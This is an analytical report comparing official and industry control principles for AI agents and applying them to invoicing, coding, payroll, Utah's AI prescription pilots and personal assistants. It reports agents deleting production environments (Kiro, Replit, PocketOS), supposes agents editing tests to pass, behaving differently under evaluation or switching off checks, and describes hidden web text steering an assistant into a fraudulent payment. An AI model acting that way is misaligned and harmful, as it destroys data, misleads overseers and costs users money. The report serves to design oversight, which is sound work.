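- **Notice:** The software immediately alerts the payments lead and the absent approver, either of whom can stop the payment if they see the message in time.
- **Later review:** By the end of the next working day, someone who did not use the override and does not report to the manager compares the payment with the bill and calls the supplier. Nobody can use the override again until this review is complete.

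The agencies' guidance supports parts of this design. They recommend issuing credentials for powerful actions only when needed and letting them expire when the job is done. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

The override has limits because a fraudster can invent an emergency. An urgent demand to pay a new bank account should make the company more suspicious, so the override leaves the account check in place. If someone misuses the override, the company can lose no more than $5,000 before another person reviews what happened. In a company with only two employees, the reviewer could be an outside accountant.

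The reviewer should also ask why the company needed the override. If the same approver is often unavailable, training a second would be safer than raising the limit or extending the two hours.

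## How far official and industry lists agree

A company writing rules like these for its invoice agent will probably start from a published list. Government agencies, researchers and an industry body have produced several since late 2025. The lists largely agree on least privilege, identity, monitoring, human oversight and the power to stop an agent. They differ on separation of duties and on whether an agent should pay invoices at all.

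### Who wrote the lists, and for whom

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the May 2026 guidance with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build, sell or run agents. The agencies offer it as general advice and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

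Two lists come from Singapore. IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a separate document that sets out priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, drawn from AI companies, governments and universities. A companion report on agents, whose findings the contributors describe as exploratory, gives ten principles. For the design stage, the contributors recommend least privilege, a traceable identity for each agent and records that investigators can audit. Before release, developers should test their agents, prepare them for attacks and make sure that groups of agents stay stable. Once agents are running, people should check that they still behave as approved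 (runtime assurance), be able to interrupt them, understand their decisions (legibility) and oversee their important actions.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 for developers and security staff. It lists risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents, so most control principles appear only as remedies.

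US standards work on agents is still in pieces. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The only outline so far covers predictive AI. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".)

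*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October, lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to counter them, with comments open until 18 December. NIST staff have also begun a blog series on agent identity, which includes *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

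None of these documents binds a private company, but US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 itself to most of their systems. An agency that runs an AI agent on a moderate-impact system must therefore already separate duties under control AC-5, even though nobody has yet written the version for agents.

### The lists side by side

The table shows where each list covers a principle, under whatever name. The last column combines SP 800-53 with the newer US work.

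| | Six-agency guidance | Singapore Consensus companion | Singapore's framework | OWASP list | US work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Explicit, with defined roles for agents | Not one of the ten | Not named; prefers several narrow agents to one powerful one | Not one of the ten risks | Control AC-5; no agent version yet |
| Layered validation | Explicit, as defence in depth | Spread across several principles | Fixed limits first, then monitoring or human review | Fixed rules check sensitive tool calls | Draft list of countermeasures to attacks |
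| Monitoring | Explicit | Auditability and runtime assurance | Explicit, with alert thresholds | Remedy for rogue agents | Two of the ten October practices |
| Human oversight | Explicit for high-impact actions | One of the ten | Explicit, with four approval triggers | Warns that agents can exploit people's trust | Counts a breach of oversight measures as an incident |
| Least privilege | Explicit | One of the ten | Explicit | Remedy for abuse of privileges | Control AC-6 |
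| Identity | A cryptographic identity for each agent | One of the ten | A unique identity tied to someone accountable | Identity abuse is one of the ten risks | Blog series under way |
| Interruption | Live interruption and rollback | One of the ten | Pausing or terminating the agent | Kill switches for rogue agents | One of the ten October practices |

Three of the sources also agree that controls should be placed where an agent can't reach them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend constraints that an agent cannot override. IMDA would rather block a tool in software than tell the agent not to use it. The Singapore Consensus calls for keeping the means of stopping an agent outside its control. The Replit deletion and Jing's experiment support the same conclusion.

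### Who may approve

The Singapore Consensus starts with a table of hazards, such as untraceable actions, and matches each to a principle. The table has no entry for a party that approves its own request, which may be why separation of duties is not among its ten principles. Parts of the idea appear elsewhere. For example, the paper calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on the agent's own reports.

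IMDA says when a person should approve an action, but not whether the approver must be someone other than the requester. It prefers several agents with narrow roles, which limits what each one can do but doesn't require any of them to check the others' work.

Even a company that adopts both the six agencies' roles and AC-5 could let employees approve requests that their own agents made. The agencies' roles divide work among agents, and AC-5 was written with people in mind.

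The lists are also vague about how much a checker must differ from the agent it checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having redundant agents validate one another's outputs. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent from the company Cyber Sierra fills in security questionnaires. An AI judge and a set of automatic scores assess each answer, and the agent revises it up to three times. Either arrangement would count as validation, but if the agent and its checkers run on similar models, they may well miss the same mistakes.

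### Which jobs an agent should have

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. On a strict reading, the invoice agent could sort incoming bills but not pay them, and it probably shouldn't handle suppliers' bank details.

The agencies aren't entirely consistent about which tasks to give agents. In their introduction they limit agents to low-risk tasks, but in their conclusion they say to begin with such tasks. They also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which an organisation that followed the introduction would never give to an agent. Perhaps they expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

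IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits and to choose controls accordingly. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. IMDA calls the process high-stakes because it involves personal data and real payments. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside protected hardware, which does the sensitive calculations and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The agent receives only employee reference codes.

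Another company, Dayos, gives its IT support agent different levels of autonomy for different requests. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Organisations in these cases already use agents for work the six agencies would rule out. The cases don't establish that this is safe, because the companies were describing their own systems and neither case study reports how often the agent made a mistake. IMDA is more cautious about immature software, and advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

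This disagreement matters more to the invoice company than anything in the table, because under one document it would have to redesign the agent's job, while under the other it could leave the job as it is and improve the controls.

### What agreement can prove

The five lists that recommend least privilege cite one another and share contributors, so they are not five independent opinions. The Singapore Consensus draws its hazards partly from the six agencies' guidance and the OWASP list. It also cites IMDA's framework or case study in support of six of its ten principles, and IMDA staff sat on its steering committee and helped coordinate the writing. IMDA refers readers to OWASP, as do the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. CISA and the NSA helped write both the May guidance and the October practices.

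Kohli's formula for panels of AI models illustrates how much this could matter. Five members whose errors had an average correlation of 0.5 would be worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent votes. Nobody has measured the correlation between the lists, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The Singapore Consensus cites Chinese, Singaporean and US government documents that stress the importance of identifying agents. Agreement between rival governments is harder to explain by shared staff. It also makes the principle less likely to be one that merely suits one country's companies, although all the governments could have read the same research.

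The number of lists that recommend a principle doesn't show how well it works. The six agencies, IMDA and the Singapore Consensus all recommend widening an agent's autonomy gradually, yet this is one of the least tested ideas in the field. Two of these three lists omit separation of duties, even though a separate policy gate in Jing's experiment stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

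Agreement has practical value whether or not the lists are right. If every customer asks for agents with their own identities and protected logs, suppliers have a reason to build those features in a compatible way. The Singapore Consensus includes this kind of compatibility among its aims.

### The case for general principles

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that agents are IT systems, because they run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over networks. Organisations should therefore protect them with what the agencies call "proven principles", such as defence in depth and continuous monitoring, instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. This lets a company use staff, tools and audits it already has.

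Past incidents give this argument some support. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, since a narrower access token and a backup out of the agent's reach are both old ideas.

General principles also tend to outlast the technology they were written for. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about least privilege in 1975, when the threat was another user on a shared computer. IMDA kept the four main areas of its framework between the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, but updated the material on communication protocols and added advice on automation bias. A rule about a particular protocol might have needed rewriting within months.

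### The case for doubt

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, makes the best-known argument against relying on principles. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published high-level principles for AI, which seemed to be converging on something like the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that medicine has four things AI development lacks: common aims and a duty to put the patient first, a long professional history with established norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Without these, agreement on broad principles may hide deep disagreement about what those principles require.

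Some of this applies less to control principles than to ethical ones. People disagree about what fairness means, but almost everyone agrees that a company should not pay a forged invoice. Accountants and security engineers also have professional norms and long experience of turning principles into checks. An inspector can check whether the invoice agent holds the bank credentials, but no comparable inspection would settle whether a hiring system is fair.

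Mittelstadt's point about accountability applies to these lists almost unchanged. A company can endorse every principle in the table, do very little to implement them, and face no penalty under any of the voluntary lists.

Elizabeth Seger accepts that broad principles are hard to turn into explicit rules, but argues that they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of AI development (*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, 2022). That is plausible for the invoice company, where a clerk who understands why nobody approves their own payment may notice a loophole that the software misses. The company still needs the software, though, because culture doesn't restrain the agent.

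Principles also leave the hardest decisions to the reader. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who may only audit the agent's work afterwards. Two companies at opposite ends of that scale could both say they practise human oversight. The lists don't specify how many false alarms are too many, or what a company should do when privacy and monitoring conflict. It is sensible to leave some decisions open, because a hospital and a bakery need different payment limits, but a company that adopts a list still has to make those decisions itself.

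The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that controls made for people do not always work for agents, though they still recommend proven principles. Identity is one example. According to IMDA, current authentication systems are typically designed for a single, unique individual. They work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or when an agent creates sub-agents. Software can also create an agent for one task and delete it minutes later, whereas an employee may keep the same account for years.

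This is more a reason to replace the mechanism than to abandon the principle. The company still needs to know who requested a payment, but it may need credentials that expire within minutes and carry a record of every delegation. The principle itself is more doubtful where a control relied on something agents lack, such as the fear of being fired, which helps separation of duties deter fraud.

### Gaps that the Singapore report admits

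The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that its ten principles are not equally mature. Least privilege comes from established security engineering, and developers already have tools for it. Researchers are still studying how to prevent failures that arise from interactions between agents.

A familiar requirement may still lack a reliable method. One example is legibility, which means that people can understand why an agent acted. The contributors call it one of the best-established requirements in the governance of advanced AI, but they also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

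The ten principles don't cover how to retire an agent safely. If the invoice company replaced its agent in March without cancelling the old credentials, someone could still use them in June. The contributors list further work on this, including how to end background tasks and preserve evidence for an audit.

They also warn that a company could satisfy every principle and still harm people who had nothing to do with its agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, similarly argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Those practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary and mainly address the organisation whose agent caused the trouble. A company in Hugging Face's position would depend on that organisation's cooperation.

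The most serious gap concerns agents that work exactly as built but competently pursue the wrong goals. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and states that it does not address this case, though the main Singapore Consensus report lists loss of control over AI among its research priorities.

Several of the ten principles would be weak against such an agent. Suppose training had rewarded the invoice agent for payments that passed review, whether or not the company owed the money. Runtime assurance checks for changes since the agent was approved, but this agent would have had the wrong goal from the start. Testing might not reveal the goal either, because agents can behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. The company might then give the agent more autonomy because its record was clean.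 Least privilege and an outside stop would still limit the damage, since neither depends on the agent's goals.

The October practices come closer to this problem. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and thereby breaches limits on its task or on human oversight. The definition would cover an invoice agent that switched off a check by itself, but it might not cover one that stayed within its permissions and paid plausible bills the company did not owe. In that case, nobody would start the response until someone noticed the missing money.

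## The principles applied to code, payments, prescriptions and personal assistants

A company that adopts a published list of principles still has to work out what each one means for its own agents. Five questions help:

- Who can act as the second party?
- Which checks have a firm right answer?
- How quickly does harm appear?
- Can anyone undo it?
- What can a person judge in the time available?

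According to IMDA, before the software company Dayos let an agent handle its IT support requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets by itself because Dayos considers them low in severity and fully reversible. The employee who asked for the reset confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly.

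Dayos's three questions don't cover who the second party is. This matters in password resets, for example, where an impostor who requests the reset also confirms it. Dayos can change the password again once it finds out, but it can't take back whatever the impostor read before the audit.

### Coding and operations agents

Software teams have plenty of checks with a clear result, such as tests that either pass or fail. Many teams also already require a second programmer to review a change before it is added to the project.

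Tests and human review both have limits. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing anything, and tests only cover what somebody thought to test. Reviewers can judge a short change in a few minutes but will struggle with one that touches 60 files. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most hidden faults got past both the visible checks and the programmers.

A coding agent can cause harm faster by running code than by writing it. A faulty change does nothing until someone deploys it, and the team can usually go back to the previous version. A command on a live system takes effect immediately and may destroy data that can't be recovered by reverting the code.

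### The Amazon outage of December 2025

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior AWS employee who called this and another recent outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

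The Decoder relays the newspaper's claim that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes.

Amazon rejects much of this. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their spending, and Amazon says it received no inquiries from them about the interruption. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

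The newspaper relied on unnamed employees, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is neutral. But the two accounts differ mainly on whether to blame the agent, and their descriptions of its permissions are consistent. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But the engineer who gave Kiro the task also answers the prompt, so this would not have brought in a second party. If a person could have made the same mistake by hand, that is a reason to require a second approval for both people and agents.

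AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A peer who approves an hour of access would not be reviewing each command run in that hour, so for deletions the peer should see the exact command and a list of what it would remove.

A team could arrange the work so few actions need this attention. The agent writes code in a sandbox with no live data and runs tests that it cannot edit. Another programmer reviews the change. A separate deployment service, which holds the only production credentials, then releases it to a small share of customers and restores the previous version if errors rise. Only commands that delete or overwrite live data would need a second person's immediate attention and a backup that the agent cannot reach.

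### A gradual rollout at GovTech

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026, according to IMDA's case study. In the first phase, GovTech let only its own employees use them, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

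GovTech used this time to build central logging and a list of approved tool servers, and tested the controls by having people attack them. In the second phase, developers in other agencies get access first, followed by outside contractors. New tool connections, starting with the design program Figma, go to GovTech's own developers first. This makes it easier for the agency to tell whether new users or new tools caused a problem.

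The agency also found that people were spending too much effort on approvals. It now lets users choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without asking. This is a good trade if the sandbox keeps any damage from spreading. IMDA's account includes no incident figures from before or after the change, so it is evidence that a large organisation can work this way, but only weak evidence that doing so prevents harm.

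### Payments and payroll

Separation of duties suits payments better than code, prescriptions or personal assistants, because a bank can enforce it by refusing any transfer that lacks a second approval. Many of the checks have definite answers, such as whether an account number matches the register. A wrong payment does harm as soon as the money arrives, and the chance of getting the money back depends on who received it.

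Companies rarely publish details of agents that move money, but IMDA's case studies include Terminal 3's payroll agent. The agent calculates salaries and government contributions, validates expense claims, cross-checks account details and pays the staff. The human resources director signs a credential that caps the total transfer and sets the contribution rates, which types of expense qualify, and the limits on claims and daily allowances. A tamper-proof log records each step, including any that the company's protected hardware blocked.

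The cap on the total equals the base salaries plus a margin. Suppose a company has 200 employees who earn $5,000 a month each, and the director allows a margin of 3%:

200 × $5,000 × 0.03 = $30,000

The agent could then pay up to $30,000 in mistaken expense claims without reaching the cap, as long as each claim stayed within the limits for a single claim. Many companies could tolerate that loss, which is far smaller than the million dollars an uncapped agent could misdirect.

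An invented employee is harder to catch. The agent cannot add one, because the credential lists the records it may use. But if somebody has already put a false name in the records and the director calculates the cap from them, the cap rises by $5,000 and every later check would pass. If the director also maintains the records, one person controls both the records and the cap, and IMDA's case study does not mention anyone else who releases the transfer. The company could close this gap by having its finance department compare the list with signed employment contracts each month, and by requiring finance to release the payment.

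Delaying settlement causes little trouble in payroll because everybody knows the pay date in advance. The company could finish the run three days early and send each of its 200 employees a draft payslip to check. An employee who is underpaid by $500 will complain, but one who is overpaid by $500 may not, and nobody will report the payslip of an invented employee. Finance should therefore use the three days to check pay rises, new names and changed accounts.

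Payroll mistakes are also easier to reverse than mistakes in most other payments, because an employer can usually recover an overpayment from someone who will be at work next month. The invoice company pays strangers, so it has no continuing relationship to help it recover the money.

Banks can also use agents without letting them handle payments. At Bank of Singapore, the private banking subsidiary of OCBC, agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. They read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them. According to IMDA, people review the work after the agents assess the income documents, and again before anyone relies on the memo. The early review matters because a wrong income figure would otherwise affect the whole analysis.

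Here the agent is only ever the maker. A reviewer can verify a dividend total against the statement, but has to judge whether a client's story makes sense. IMDA refers to "designated human reviewers" without describing them, but a relationship manager who wants the client's business should not be the only reviewer.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments that patients put on their skin, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. An adult patient proves their identity, gives consent, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes.

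ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

1. **The first 100 patients.** Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. **Up to 500 patients.** The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
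3. **After that.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company therefore can't decide by itself to give its system more freedom. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment, so Nolla can't rewrite the safety plan alone either. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm, which gives the company a financial reason to catch mistakes.

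### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

If the true rate of serious errors is p, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The results for Nolla's first two stages are:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
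| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

After a clean record over 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Samples of these sizes would expose a system that often goes badly wrong, but probably not one that seriously harms one patient in 1,000, or ten people if 10,000 used it.

Nolla's actual target is harder to learn from than the table suggests, because it counts serious adverse events rather than serious errors. During the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, so a lack of adverse events reflects the physicians' work as well as the system's. The prescriptions they refused or changed would be better evidence of the system's performance. A side effect that takes two months to develop might also appear only after a four-week stage has ended.

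The monthly sample is better at finding a pattern than at protecting a particular patient. Suppose the system writes 2,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage, and 10 of them (0.5%) are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). After a few months, the physicians would very likely know that something was wrong. But on average, the sample would miss nine of the ten bad prescriptions each month. The rule about side effects would bring some of those nine to a physician. It would miss patients who don't report anything, for example because they have a different skin condition and the treatment does nothing.

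The short list of permitted treatments makes these numbers easier to accept. A 0.5% rate of serious errors would be alarming if the system could prescribe anything. When the worst available choice is the wrong cream, few errors can be serious, and the patient can often limit the harm by stopping treatment. Restricting the list applies the principle of least privilege, and it protects patients from the first day, during the months it takes to gather the statistics.

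### What counts as agreement with a physician

In an earlier Utah pilot, the rate at which physicians agreed with an AI system depended on how agreement was defined. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months, when physicians reviewed the system's decisions. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%.

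If Utah had held Doctronic to Nolla's 95% target, the company would have failed by the first measure and passed by the second. In every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would want more information on about 65 of them, and neither physician would accept about 22. Some of those disagreements must be trivial, but in a percentage, a quibble over paperwork counts the same as a dangerous drug interaction. Publishing the number of disagreements at each level of severity would be more useful.

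The small sample also makes the threshold imprecise. If physicians agreed with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

Doctronic's physicians worked from information the AI had gathered. A policy gate has the same weakness when it relies on the maker's account of a payment. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, neither physician would learn whether the patient had it, and both might agree with a bad decision as a result. For a sample of cases, a physician could phone the patient and take the history again without seeing the AI's version. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

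When the system declined to renew and passed a clinical question to a physician, the physician considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients trouble but might let more bad renewals through. The 91% and 97% figures predate any such change, so the company would need to measure agreement again.

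Published descriptions of Doctronic's safeguards differ on how reviewed cases are counted. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If 250 renewals in a class contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors in that class is probably below 1.2%. But if the 250 patients are spread over 190 drugs, some drugs might not come up at all.

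In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended immediately and said it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The state answered that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. According to TechTarget, it also said the AI could not start new prescriptions, change treatments or handle controlled substances.

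Less than six months later, Utah let Nolla's system start new prescriptions, though only for acne. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. Bringing in the board before a launch would have been better, because it is a second party with medical knowledge and no stake in either company.

### Personal assistants

Personal assistants, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, run errands for one person. That person requests a purchase, approves it and loses the money if it goes wrong. Nobody else in the household shares these duties, so the assistant's provider, the bank or the merchant has to take on one of them.

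The user is still a good judge of some things. Nobody else knows whether they would enjoy a hotel near the harbour. But they may have no idea whether the booking site is genuine, and in Yan's experiment, people who approved every action still let through about 40% of those that went beyond their request. Each of the other parties knows something the user doesn't:

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | Its weakness |
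|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The user's request and the agent's actions | Hold or refuse an action that doesn't match the request | May earn money from purchases |
| Bank | The recipient, the amount and past payments | Set limits, delay a payment or ask the user directly | Doesn't know what the user asked for |
| Merchant | The order and the delivery address | Offer a cancellation period or a refund | Profits from the sale |

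Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon for under $300, and hidden text on a web page causes it to pay $280 to a fraudulent site. The amount is within the limit, and a fraudulent merchant won't offer a refund. If the bank notices that the recipient's account is two days old, it can hold the payment and ask the user to confirm it in the bank's own app, which shows the recipient's name and the account's age. The user still approves the payment, but now with evidence that did not come from the assistant.

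This works only if the assistant can't answer the bank's question. An assistant that can read its user's text messages can read a confirmation code, and one that controls the user's phone may be able to press the button itself. The bank should require something the assistant cannot supply, such as a fingerprint.

None of the three parties sees the whole transaction. To address this, a user could sign a short permit modelled on Terminal 3's payroll credential, such as "one hotel in Lisbon, up to $300, valid until midnight". The permit would be sent with the payment so that the bank and the merchant could compare it with the order. It wouldn't expose a fake hotel, but it would stop an assistant from spending the $300 on gift cards. IMDA recommends that agents use standard commerce protocols where these exist, and names ones from OpenAI, Google and Alipay.

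Information is often harder to recover than money. Google and several Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a web browser. One task, filling in applications for social assistance, tested whether the agents would leave out personal details that the form did not require. In a significant number of cases, they included them. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed they had to pass on everything they knew.

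A user who glances at a completed form may not notice an unnecessary sentence about their health, and nobody can recall the form once it is sent. A fixed rule would help more than a prompt. The provider could store medical and financial details separately and release an item only when the user ticks it for that form. For email, the provider could hold each message to a new recipient for ten minutes, which would be a minor inconvenience and give the user time to cancel.

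Some assistants have no provider that can do any of this. OpenClaw, which people can download and run themselves, works through chat programs such as Telegram and Slack and launched with limited security controls. IMDA recommends keeping it away from sensitive data, giving it its own accounts and testing whether the restrictions hold by trying forbidden actions. It also advises organisations not to leave the agent unsupervised for long, but most people want an assistant that can work without supervision.

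A company can use protections that are impractical for a private user. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's case studies, has employees vet outside messages before they reach its public-facing agent. A private user who did the same would have to read their own email, which is work the assistant was meant to take over.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, notes that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure safety alone. When people run their own assistants, mainly the bank and the merchant are left to share that responsibility. Such users would be wise to give the assistant a prepaid card with $200 on it rather than access to their main account.

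When a company provides the assistant, its interests can conflict with the user's. Utah's agreement with Nolla requires the company to label advertisements and disclose any business ties behind a recommended product, and forbids it to sell patients' data. An assistant that chooses a hotel has the same conflict of interest as one that chooses a cream, and similar rules would help users judge its recommendations. Barring providers from disclaiming liability, as Utah does, would also give them a reason to hold suspicious payments instead of leaving everything to the user.

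### Comparing the four uses

Least privilege does much of the work in all four uses. It keeps production credentials away from the coding agent, salaries away from the payroll agent and most drugs away from the prescribing system, and the prepaid card does the same for a personal assistant. The four main principles vary more:

| Use | Carries the most weight | Weakest | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
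| Coding and operations | Layered validation, because tests and sandboxes give quick, firm answers | Human oversight, because people approve dangerous commands and miss hidden faults | Separate production credentials; a second person for each deletion; backups out of the agent's reach |
| Payments | Separation of duties, because a bank can enforce it | Monitoring, because an alarm may come after the money has gone | Holds on new accounts; somebody independent to check the records behind the payment |
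| Prescriptions | Human oversight, because a physician can judge a single case well | Monitoring, because small samples miss rare harm and most individual errors | Counts of errors by severity and type of drug; independent reviewers; follow-up with patients who report nothing |
| Personal assistants | Layered validation, mainly through limits that the bank and the provider enforce | Separation of duties, because one user fills every role | Confirmation through a channel the assistant can't control; signed spending permits; delays on messages and payments to new recipients |
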